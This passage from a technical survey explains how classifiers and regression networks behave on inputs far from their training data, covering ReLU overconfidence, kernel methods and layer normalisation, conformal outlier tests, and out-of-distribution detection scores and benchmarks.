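Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a similar result for predicting a number instead of a class. Suppose two candidate curves differ by $\varepsilon$ (root mean square) over the training region, and someone has $n$ observations with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Whatever method they use to choose between the curves, for at least one of the two its chance of choosing correctly is no more than

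$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and 100 observations, this is 60%, barely better than a coin toss. A larger sample would separate these two curves, but for any sample size there are pairs too close to separate, and they can differ by any amount outside the training region.

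Their example is the sine function and a degree-nine polynomial that nearly matches it between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. A network trained on the sine in that interval had an error of 0.3% there and 156% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. A second network, which differed only in taking $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$, had an error of 0.3% in both intervals. If the polynomial had been the true curve, the second network's predictions beyond $\pi$ would have been off by 99.8%.

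### Normalised and unnormalised scores

A kernel density classifier estimates each $p_k$ by placing a small bump, the kernel, on every training point of the class and averaging the bumps. For the earlier classes, A with the values 1 to 5 and B with 7 to 11, Gaussian bumps with a standard deviation of 1 give B an estimated density of 0.2 at the point 9 and $2 \times 10^{-19}$ at 20. A's density at 20 is even smaller, about $10^{-50}$. Dividing B's density by the sum of the two gives B a probability that falls short of 1 by only $5 \times 10^{-32}$, even though, by the same estimates, neither class is at all likely to produce a value near 20.

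Very small values for both unnormalised densities suggest that the input is far from the training data, but dividing by their total discards this information. Beyond about 50, both densities are too small for the usual floating-point numbers, so a program that does not work with logarithms computes 0/0.

The near-certainty at 20 also depends on the kernel. A Cauchy kernel has much heavier tails, so the ratio of the two densities approaches 1 far from the data. The table shows the probability of class B, in percent, for several classifiers trained on the same ten points.

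| Classifier | At 9 | At 14 | At 20 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimate, Gaussian kernel | 99.99 | Almost 100 | Almost 100 | Almost 100 |
| Density estimate, Cauchy kernel | 94 | 85 | 71 | 50.3 |
| Gaussian kernel sums passed through a softmax | 92 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Vote share among three nearest neighbours | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The third row is a simple radial basis function (RBF) network. It adds up the same Gaussian bumps as the first row, apart from a constant factor, but turns the sums into probabilities with a softmax. The softmax gives class $k$ with score $f_k$ the probability

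$$\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Far from the data, every score shrinks to zero, so every exponential in the softmax approaches 1 and the classes get nearly equal shares. The softmax depends on the differences between scores, which also shrink to zero, whereas dividing each score by the total depends on their ratios, which become very large.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give a distance beyond which an RBF network must be close to undecided. With $K$ classes and scores $f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma\|x - x_l\|^2}$, every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

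$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. For the network in the table, with $\gamma = 1/2$ and $\alpha = 10$, both probabilities are within one percentage point of 50% at any distance above about 3.5. The scores in this theorem have no constant term. If they did, the probabilities at large distances would approach values set by the constants, much as the simplified support vector machine gives all very distant points the same label.

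A nearest-neighbour classifier always has some closest training points to take votes from, however far away the input is. The vote share is the same for an input of 14 as for an input of a million.

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random. It starts from a prior mean and a kernel, which describes how strongly the values at two points are correlated, and updates both on the training data. If the correlation fades with distance, the data have almost no influence on the prediction for a remote input, which returns to the prior mean with the prior's full uncertainty. For two classes and a prior that favours neither, the predicted probability is one half. The return to the prior depends on the kernel, and with a linear kernel the predictions can grow without limit.

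### ReLU networks along a ray

Many neural networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides. Within each region, the same hidden units are active (have nonzero outputs), so the network computes a single affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

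Hein and colleagues follow a ray from the origin outwards. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again, and there are only finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score of class $k$ at distance $r$ in direction $u$ is

$$f_k(ru) = r\,\langle v_k, u\rangle + a_k,$$

where the vector $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ stay the same all the way out. If one class has a steeper slope $\langle v_k, u\rangle$ than all the others, its lead grows in proportion to $r$, and its softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes share the same vector $v_k$ in any region. It then holds for almost every direction, the exceptions being those in which two classes tie exactly for the steepest slope.

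If the scores of two classes start out equal and the gap between them grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the leading class has probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5r})$ at distance $r$. This is 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20. LDA behaves the same way, with a gap that grew by 2.4 per unit in the earlier example.

A common correction for overconfidence divides all the scores by a constant called the temperature. This does not stop the probability from tending to 1 as the distance grows. With a temperature of 10, the probability reaches 0.993 at distance 100 instead of 10.

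Hein and colleagues tested this on networks trained on four image collections. They took images of random noise and multiplied every pixel by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers). Scaling can push pixel values outside the valid range, so the theorem does not apply directly to real images. But when they brought the values back into that range, ordinarily trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

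### Training against high confidence

Their first remedy, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds as many noise images to the training data as there are real ones, and penalises the network for favouring any class on them. The second, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), searches near each noise image for the variant on which the network is most confident, and penalises that confidence. The table gives the average confidence, in percent, of networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the lowest possible value is 10.

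| Images shown to the network | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Classrooms | 73.8 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |

Neither remedy made the networks less accurate on CIFAR-10. Both worked very well on noise and fairly well on house numbers, but made no difference for photographs that resemble the training images. They also cannot remove the high confidence far from the training data, because the trained model is still a ReLU network. On CIFAR-10, ACET only pushed this confidence farther out, raising the median scaling factor from 8.1 to 45.3. On CIFAR-100, the factor stayed at 9.9.

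Removing it requires a different architecture. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an extra class for foreign inputs. The ordinary class scores are linear in the features $g_i(x)$ from the network's last hidden layer, but the score of the extra class uses their squares:

$$f_{\text{extra}}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, g_i(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0.$$

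As the features grow, the squared terms eventually exceed any linear score. So for ReLU networks, under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues, the extra class has the highest score far enough along almost every ray.

The extra class may win only at a great distance from the training data. Suppose the two ordinary scores are 0 and $0.5r$, as before, and the extra class has the score $0.01r^2 - 5$. At distance 20, the leading ordinary class still has a probability of 0.9999. The extra class overtakes it only at about 58, and by 70 the ordinary class's probability has fallen to 0.0001. How well the method works at moderate distances depends on the examples used to train the extra class. Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 assorted images.

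They compared the method, called PreLoad, with a plain extra class whose score is linear, and with Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to give every class equal probability on foreign images. They set each threshold to accept 95% of genuine inputs. The table shows the percentage of foreign inputs that networks trained on CIFAR-10 accepted at those thresholds. The distant inputs were noise images multiplied by 10,000, and the nearer ones came from six test sets, four of other images and two of noise.

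| Method | Distant inputs | Nearer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0 | 51.1 |
| Outlier Exposure | 100.0 | 11.7 |
| Plain extra class | 20.0 | 5.7 |
| PreLoad | 0.0 | 6.0 |

The plain extra class does just as well as the squares on the nearer inputs, but the squares matter for the distant ones. The plain extra class accepted an average of 20% of the distant inputs over five training runs, with a standard error of 20 points, as would happen if four runs rejected every distant input and one accepted them all.

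### Drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' predictions often moved towards a single constant. This was close to the best constant answer, meaning the one that minimises the average training loss for a model that ignores its input. For an ordinary classifier, that is the share of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it is 10% for each. This tendency is the opposite of the routine overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs that the theorem might suggest.

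They trained networks on eight datasets, mostly images but also product reviews, with three different loss functions. The test data included sketches of familiar objects, skin photographs from other countries and images with added noise or blur. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The score ranged from 0.5, if the two were indistinguishable, to 1, if the classifier separated them perfectly. For all three loss functions, the higher the score, the closer the networks' predictions tended to be to the best constant prediction.

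Some of the networks predicted a number together with its uncertainty, and their predicted uncertainty rose as inputs became less familiar. This matches the best constant prediction for these networks, which has a large uncertainty. Small outputs on unfamiliar inputs could explain why a softmax gives even probabilities, but they would not alone explain this rise in uncertainty.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's later layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. After training, the weights respond mainly to the few directions in which the features of training inputs tend to lie. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced an output close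 to the best constant.

The result has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead a network, its predictions moved away from the constant even though the inputs had become less familiar. In a network that estimates age from faces, blur moved predictions towards the constant, but speckled noise moved them away. The network estimated higher ages for speckled faces, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. One of the main tests, on product reviews, is also weaker than it looks because the researchers kept only unfamiliar examples that a network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident on their errors, so this selection alone would bring predictions closer to the constant.

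A designer can also choose the loss function so that the constant prediction is useful. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward for each possible action: 1 for the correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for any fixed label is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so the best constant prediction gives abstaining the highest reward. As inputs became less familiar, these networks abstained more often and received more reward than standard classifiers, which almost never abstained. This shows that the loss function matters, but the comparison favoured the reward-predicting networks because the standard classifiers had no confidence threshold below which to abstain.

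### Distance and direction

The two findings are compatible because Hein and colleagues vary how far an input lies in a given direction, while Kang and colleagues mostly vary the direction. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every score, so the gap between two classes' scores is the distance from the origin times a slope that depends only on the direction. Suppose the gap grows by 0.5 per unit in the directions of typical training inputs but by only 0.01 in an unfamiliar one. At distance 10, confidence is 99.3% in the familiar direction and 52.5% in the unfamiliar one, matching the drift that Kang and colleagues observed. At distance 1,000, confidence in the unfamiliar direction reaches 99.995%, as the theorem predicts. The theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of length at most 1, so it does not cover inputs scaled up without limit.

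The drift toward a constant prediction is also only partial. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were less confident on photographs from other datasets than on their own test images, as expected if predictions revert to a constant. But their average confidence on those photographs was still between 74% and 80%, far above the 10% of the best constant prediction. On noise it was 82.5%, higher than on any of the other datasets, although noise looks much less like the training images.

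Pixel values have a fixed range, so a camera cannot produce an image 10,000 times brighter than white. Other features, such as time, have no such limit. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) use time, a brain scan and a patient's history to predict whether the patient is cognitively normal, is mildly impaired or has Alzheimer's disease. They trained on data from 2005 to 2008 and tested on scans of earlier participants taken between 2016 and 2025. They show that the ReLU theorem applies to such long-term predictions, so a standard network becomes overconfident as the date moves away from the training period.

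Their remedy treats the weights in the last layer as uncertain and averages the predictions over many plausible values. In the earlier example, suppose the growth in the gap has a mean of 0.5 per unit and a standard deviation of 0.25. Far out, each plausible network is almost certain of one class or the other, so the average confidence approaches the probability that the growth is positive, which is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%, instead of 100%. Averaging limits the confidence but need not make it low. Hoffmann and Klein report substantially better long-term predictions with their method, but they tested it on only 103 later observations.

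### How newer networks extrapolate

Few current networks are plain ReLU networks, so it matters how far these results carry over. A formula that Pedro Domingos published in 2020 helps to compare architectures. It expresses a trained network's output as its output before training plus a weighted sum over the training points. Each point's weight depends on the error there during training and on a kernel, which measures how similarly small changes in the network's parameters would affect the outputs at that point and at the new input. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the formula to commonly used optimisers such as Adam, although their assumptions exclude ReLU. They stress that two inputs can be far apart and still count as similar under this kernel. The training points can therefore still influence the output at a distant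 input, whereas with a Gaussian kernel their influence fades with distance.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies this kernel for infinitely wide networks, whose average predictions match those of a Gaussian process. For ReLU networks, the kernel grows without limit as the input gets larger, and for some training sets so does the output. With at least one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the kernel stays bounded, and so does the average output, whatever the training data. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by 1,000 doesn't change the result.

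In a test on real data, Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks to predict a measure of structural similarity for proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance for the larger proteins, compared with 31% for networks without it. On proteins in the training range, both performed about equally well.

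Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation also prevents a classifier's confidence from tending to 1. They add that batch normalisation, a similar operation, gives no such guarantee. It limits the scores of the training data, but not those of a distant input. Even the bound that layer normalisation puts on the scores is weak protection, because a gap of 10 between scores is enough for a confidence of 99.995%.

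In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small networks on the function $x^2$ between −3 and 3, using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. Outside that range, the outputs of 14 networks kept growing in both directions, roughly along straight lines, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens out on the other. In the exception, every unit was off on the left, so the output there flattened to a constant. A ReLU network whose units all switch off in some direction would violate the condition of Hein and colleagues' theorem, though they found it hard to imagine a normally trained network that does so. All units are much less likely to switch off together in a wide network with many inputs.

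Rocha and colleagues also try to reconcile the growth with the drift that Kang and colleagues found. They limit their claim to regression networks without normalisation, and note that a softmax cannot output more than 1. This does not fully resolve the conflict, because the theorem of Hein and colleagues is about softmax probabilities that tend to 1. Normalisation also cannot be the main cause of the drift, because Kang and colleagues saw the same shrinking features in networks without it. Ziomek and colleagues argue more convincingly that, with very many inputs, the kernel hardly varies until an input becomes large, so predictions for unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size stay close to a constant.

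A model pretrained on large amounts of other data still depends on the form of its inputs. Aguilar and colleagues gave the sine problem to TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. With the same weights, its error beyond the training interval was 226% when the input was $x$ and 0.1% when the inputs were $\sin x$ and $\cos x$.

A model that correctly assumes the form of a pattern can even answer some inputs far from its training data. Rocha and colleagues used a wave pattern whose frequency changes with the distance from its centre. For a model that had recovered the exact formula, the training data determined the answer to 56.3% of the distant queries. Ensembles, which estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among separately trained networks, gave confident but wrong answers to those queries. Distance-based measures rated the same queries as the most uncertain.

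## Detecting that an input lies outside the training data

A classifier can assign a high probability to a class even when the input is far from its training data, so many systems add a detector that decides whether the classifier should label the input. The detector computes a score $s(x)$, which measures how well an input $x$ fits the training distribution, and rejects any input that scores below a threshold. A false rejection occurs when the detector rejects an input from the training distribution, and a miss occurs when it accepts an input from outside that distribution. Raising the threshold reduces misses but causes more false rejections.

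### Setting the threshold

Choosing a threshold requires only genuine inputs that were not used for training. With 1,000 such inputs, a threshold at the 50th lowest score should reject about 5% of future genuine inputs. The training inputs themselves would give a misleading threshold because the model was fitted to them. For example, if the score depends on the distance to the nearest training point, that distance is zero for every training point.

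Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, make "about 5%" precise. With $n$ held-out scores, where low scores are suspicious, the conformal p-value of a new input is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose we have scores for 99 held-out inputs. An input stranger than all of them gets $p = 1/100 = 0.01$, the lowest possible value, and an input stranger than all but three gets 0.04. Refusing every input with $p \le 0.05$ falsely rejects at most 5% of genuine inputs, by the same symmetry that gave the formula for points outside a hull. A genuine new input is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five strangest. The 5% limit holds for any score, distribution and sample size, as long as the new input comes from the same source as the held-out ones.

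However, the 5% is an average over possible held-out samples, and a user has only one. With 99 scores, the actual false rejection rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and it falls outside 2% to 9% in one sample out of ten. With 9,999 scores, the standard deviation is 0.2 points. Bates and colleagues also construct more cautious p-values that are valid for the user's own sample with a probability chosen in advance, but using them can mean catching fewer foreign inputs.

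Most alarms can be false even when the false rejection rate is low. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are foreign, a 5% rate gives about 495 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a correction for multiple tests, keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs below a chosen level. Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a whole batch is genuine, needs adjustment because all the p-values depend on the same held-out scores. With three times as many new inputs as held-out scores, an unadjusted Fisher test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 20% of the time.

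None of this limits the miss rate. A random score also falsely rejects 5% of genuine inputs, while missing 95% of foreign ones.

### When every class refuses the input

A classifier can also compute a separate p-value for each class, using only held-out members of that class. *Classification with Reject Option* defines the prediction set as all labels whose p-value exceeds the chosen level. The set is empty if the input fits no class well enough, and *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) treats an empty set as abstention.

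In the earlier example, classes A and B have means 3 and 9. If each has 99 held-out values, all within 2.5 units of its mean, and the score is the negative distance to the class mean, then an input at 14 or at 6 has a p-value of 0.01 for both classes. At the 5% level, its prediction set is therefore empty. At 9, the set contains only B. If the classes overlapped, the set for a value between them could contain both labels. The method therefore gives different results for ambiguous inputs (both labels) and distant ones (no labels), which a single confidence score often fails to distinguish.

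When an input belongs to a known class, the test rules out that class at most 5% of the time on average. The prediction set is empty only if the test rules out every class, so the false rejection rate is also at most 5%. Each class needs at least 19 held-out members, because with fewer the p-value cannot be as low as 0.05.

The choice of score determines how many foreign inputs get an empty set. In *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, Guan and Tibshirani (2019) compared three scores: the density of each class, the ratio of that density to the density of all training data, and the ratio of the class density to the density of the test inputs. Their method, BCOPS, is based on the third. They used simulated data with ten features and two classes that differed mainly in the first feature. A third of the test inputs were foreign and differed from both classes in the second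 feature.

| Score | Foreign inputs with an empty set | Genuine inputs given exactly the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Class density | 46% | 57% |
| Ratio to training density | 20% | 94% |
| Ratio to test density (BCOPS) | 84% | 95% |

The density score treats all ten features alike, although only one separates the classes. The ratio of class density to training density picks out that feature but not a second one, which identifies the foreign inputs. BCOPS can learn to use both features because it trains a classifier to tell each class from the unlabelled test inputs. But it needs a batch of test inputs that already contains foreign examples, so it is of little use for the first foreign input a system receives.

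### What the common scores measure

The simplest score for a neural network is the largest class probability after the softmax. A common alternative, the energy score, is $\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, where $f_k$ is the raw score of class $k$. Two inputs with raw scores of (10, 0) and (2, −8) have identical class probabilities, but their energy scores are about 10 and 2, because energy keeps the overall level of the raw scores and the softmax discards it. Both scores miss foreign inputs that the network sees as strongly resembling one class, and both penalise genuine inputs that fit several classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that confidence scores could not separate pictures of striped textures from ordinary photographs.

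Another approach takes the features from the network's last hidden layer and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, usually with one covariance matrix for all classes. This works only if foreign inputs have unusual features. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs were almost the same as those of cats, because training had never required the network to distinguish them. The distance score had an AUROC of 54%, where 50% is chance. AUROC is the probability that a random genuine input scores higher than a random foreign one.

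Nearest-neighbour scores measure the distance to the closest known examples instead. But they depend on the same features and may reject genuine inputs where examples are sparse. *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) compares distances in several layers. At each layer, it finds the nearest held-out examples and tests whether those of one class are significantly closer than those of another. It then combines the results across layers and abstains if the evidence favours no class.

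An input can be much closer to one class than to the others and still be far from all of them. p-DkNN therefore also rejects inputs that are too far from the convex hull of the predicted class. The limit must allow some distance outside the hull, because even ordinary inputs rarely fall inside a hull in high dimensions. In a test with three clusters in a plane, Dziedzic and colleagues placed foreign points ten units beyond one of the clusters. p-DkNN rejected all of these points, always because of the hull check, while softmax confidence accepted them all. The hull check cannot detect foreign inputs that fall in empty parts of the hull.

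Dziedzic and colleagues compared the methods on real images at similar false rejection rates. Their method, p-DkNN, accepted fewer images from outside the training data than softmax confidence did in five of eight pairings. A clothing classifier accepted 16% of handwritten digits with p-DkNN and 75% with softmax confidence. For a digit classifier shown clothing pictures, the rates were 17% and 7%. They report that a strict version of p-DkNN can reject 10% of genuine digits, although the underlying network classifies about 99% of them correctly.

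### Why a density model can prefer foreign images

Generative models can estimate the density of the training data directly, but low density is an unreliable sign that an input lies outside that data. These models sometimes assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. This can happen even if the density estimate is perfect, because a region of high density can be so small that its total probability is almost zero.

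Suppose the training data have 1,000 independent features, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the origin, but nearly every example lies about 32 units away. Foreign inputs whose features have half that standard deviation lie about 16 units from the origin. A typical foreign input has a density about $10^{163}$ times that of a typical training example, so a density threshold would accept it.

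One remedy is to test whether an input is typical, for example by checking whether its distance from the origin is close to 32. This would catch these foreign inputs, but the result depends on the property measured. Li and colleagues point out that the origin has a very atypical length but a perfectly typical feature average, since the features of ordinary examples also average close to zero.

The level of detail matters too. They imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will correctly rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, but this doesn't help it find animals that are neither.

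In real image models, low-level patterns among pixels can also influence the density more than the picture's subject does. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained to remove noise from ImageNet photographs. It often reconstructed pictures of textures accurately although it had never trained on them, so its reconstruction error failed to show that they lay outside the training data. The model did reasonably well at detecting pictures of plants and animals from another collection.

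A more basic difficulty is that density describes only one of the two distributions involved. Suppose genuine inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and foreign ones with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The best score ranks inputs from low to high and has an AUROC of 92%. Scoring inputs by the exact density of the genuine ones gives 86%, because very low values then also count as suspicious. But without knowing where foreign inputs lie, there is no reason to treat very low values as genuine.

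### Depth inside a neural network

Data depth can also serve as a detector. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, apply it to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For each text, their method, TRUSTED, averages the network's internal features over all layers. It then computes the depth of this average among the training texts with the same predicted label, and rejects the input if the depth is too low. The depth is

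$$D(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min\{F_j(z),\, 1 - F_j(z)\},$$

where $F_j(z)$ is the share of those training texts at or below $z$ along the $j$th of $m$ random directions.

This average usually stays positive just outside the hull, because a point there still lies among the data in most directions. Tukey depth is zero there because it takes the minimum over directions. A random sample of directions also estimates an average more reliably than a minimum.

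Colombo and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of reviews, news topics and questions, using texts from other datasets as foreign inputs. The table gives averages over 1,440 combinations of network, dataset and training run. The last column gives the false rejection rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of foreign texts.

| Score | Features | AUROC | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
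| Softmax confidence | Class probabilities | 89.7% | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Last layer | 93.8% | 19.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Average of all layers | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Depth | Last layer | 92.6% | 37.8% |
| Depth (TRUSTED) | Average of all layers | 97.0% | 15.4% |

On the last layer alone, depth did worse than Mahalanobis distance, so the advantage of TRUSTED, Colombo and colleagues' method, comes from combining depth with the averaged layers. The advantage also depends on the task. For the question classifiers, Mahalanobis distance falsely rejected 4.4% of genuine texts, compared with 12.2% for TRUSTED. Even the best method in the table falsely rejected about one genuine text in seven on average.

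### Detection rates in recent benchmarks

Most image benchmarks fix the false rejection rate at 5% and report the miss rate. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors this way with a strong image classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table shows the lowest miss rate among the detectors for each collection of foreign images.

| Foreign images | Lowest miss rate |
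|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a collection checked for known classes | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| Animal and plant species | 40.2% |
| IN1k-OOD, the hardest earlier collection | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures overstate how well the detectors would perform in practice, because the best detector differs between collections and a user would have to choose one without knowing which foreign inputs will arrive. But some older collections contain images of known classes, which lowers the figures because a detector that correctly accepts those images is scored as having missed them.

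The new collection is deliberately difficult. Rozumnyi and colleagues searched ImageNet's validation images for ones that belong to none of its classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. Human checkers had accepted these images when ImageNet was made, and over half show something closely related to the labelled class. The 65% figure therefore applies to images that closely resemble ImageNet's classes rather than to all images outside them.

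Softmax confidence alone does worse. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on three collections and found that they missed an average of 66.5% of outside inputs, again with 5% of familiar inputs wrongly rejected. The largest model, pretrained on a huge collection of internet images, missed between 45% and 56%.

Their results for text were worse still. They used a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Across four confidence scores, the miss rate was 95–96% for sentence pairs based on image captions and 83–88% for pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles. At a 5% false rejection rate, a random score would miss 95%. But the caption pairs pose the same task with the same three labels, so the model may well label many of them correctly, and accepting a pair counts as a miss even when the model labels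 it correctly.

Detection can also fail almost completely outside images and text. *MOOD* (2026) covers the prediction of material properties in 264 settings. Every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within one percentage point of chance. The best had a mean of 53.1%, and supervised probes, which learn from labelled examples, reached only 55.4%. A method that works well on plant photographs therefore needs testing again before it is used on crystals.

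### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that such failures come from the features a classifier learns, not from poorly designed scores. They start from the premise that training encourages a classifier to learn only features that help separate its own classes. A foreign input may therefore match a known class in every feature the network has, as the dogs did, and no score computed from those features can then tell the two apart.

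To measure how often this happens, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both genuine and foreign images, though a real detector would not have the foreign images to train on. Even with the largest network's features, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult collection was below 95%. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is true for linear classifiers on that network's features. A nonlinear classifier might do better, and networks with broader training had smaller shortfalls.

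Even where the features differ, which differences are useful for detection depends on which foreign inputs arrive. When Li and colleagues used the foreign images to choose which combinations of features to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But the combinations that helped most with one collection of foreign images made detection worse on others.

An experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues supports this premise but weakens the first. They used a model that compares images with written class names. With only the names of the 1,000 known classes, its best miss rate on the new collection was 71.8%. Adding similar but foreign names suggested by a language model lowered it to 51.3%, and adding the correct names of the foreign objects lowered it to 6.0%. The model's features contained the necessary information, but a detector could not use it well without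 the names of the foreign objects.

Critics of confidence scores argue that being unsure which label is right differs from being unsure whether any label is right. A classifier may be undecided about a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, even though both objects are known classes. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet pictures with several valid labels had much higher uncertainty than other ImageNet pictures, and that confidence scores separated these multi-label pictures from images outside the training data with an AUROC of only about 60%. This finding is the most convincing part of the case against confidence scores, and it agrees with the earlier results on ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing.

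They then consider the usual remedies:

- Combining confidence with feature distance helped on textures but not consistently elsewhere, and it cannot help when both signals look normal.
- Training the network to be uncertain on a set of foreign images improved detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than ten points on altered or differently sourced images of known classes.
- Adding an "other" class worked when later foreign inputs resembled the examples of that class. A network that learned "other" from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which resembled porcupines, one of its known classes.
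- Larger networks with broader pretraining did better, though a substantial gap remained between the best detector and the linear classifier that had seen foreign images.

Li and colleagues' objection to Bayesian methods is less convincing. These methods measure uncertainty about the network's parameters, which Li and colleagues say vanishes with unlimited training data, even though foreign inputs still exist. That is true of the simple model they tested, a linear layer on fixed features. In a more flexible model, many parameter settings can fit unlimited data inside the training region but give different predictions outside it, so uncertainty there need not vanish. Practical approximations of Bayesian methods may not preserve those differences.

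Answers to "the wrong question" can still be useful. Unusual features are only a proxy for foreign origin, but detection based on them missed just 1.2% of the plant photographs. The argument does show that success on one kind of foreign input gives little assurance about another. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. BCOPS does something close to this by comparing each class with the test inputs, but it needs a sample of those inputs.

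### Far away but still answerable

Even a perfect measure of an input's distance from the training data would not show whether a model can learn to predict that input from the data. Rocha and colleagues show this with the wave pattern mentioned earlier, $\sin(x^2+y^2)$. They trained models on 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the centre, then had them predict values at distances between 2.2 and 4.

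The pattern repeats whenever $x^2+y^2$ increases by $2\pi$, or about 6.28. At distance 3, $x^2+y^2$ is 9, and subtracting 6.28 gives 2.72, which corresponds to a distance of 1.65. The training data cover that distance, so anyone who knows the pattern repeats can read off the answer. The nearer query, at distance 2.4, cannot be answered this way, because $x^2+y^2$ is 5.76 and no shift by a whole number of periods brings it into the training range.

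Queries with such an answer, the 56.3% mentioned earlier, were on average farther from the nearest training point than the rest (1.16 units compared with 0.82), so distance-based measures rated them as more doubtful. A distance detector abstained on all of the distant queries, whether or not they had an answer in the data.

A program that searched through possible formulas found the repeating pattern from the training data alone, and its answers to these queries were correct to about 16 decimal places. It succeeded because its building blocks included the sine function. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine, the search returned a wrong formula without warning, though the formula's poor fit to the training data revealed the error. So "answerable" here means answerable by someone who assumes that the pattern keeps repeating. The data cannot confirm that assumption, since a function that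 stopped repeating at distance 2.2 would have produced the same 1,200 points.

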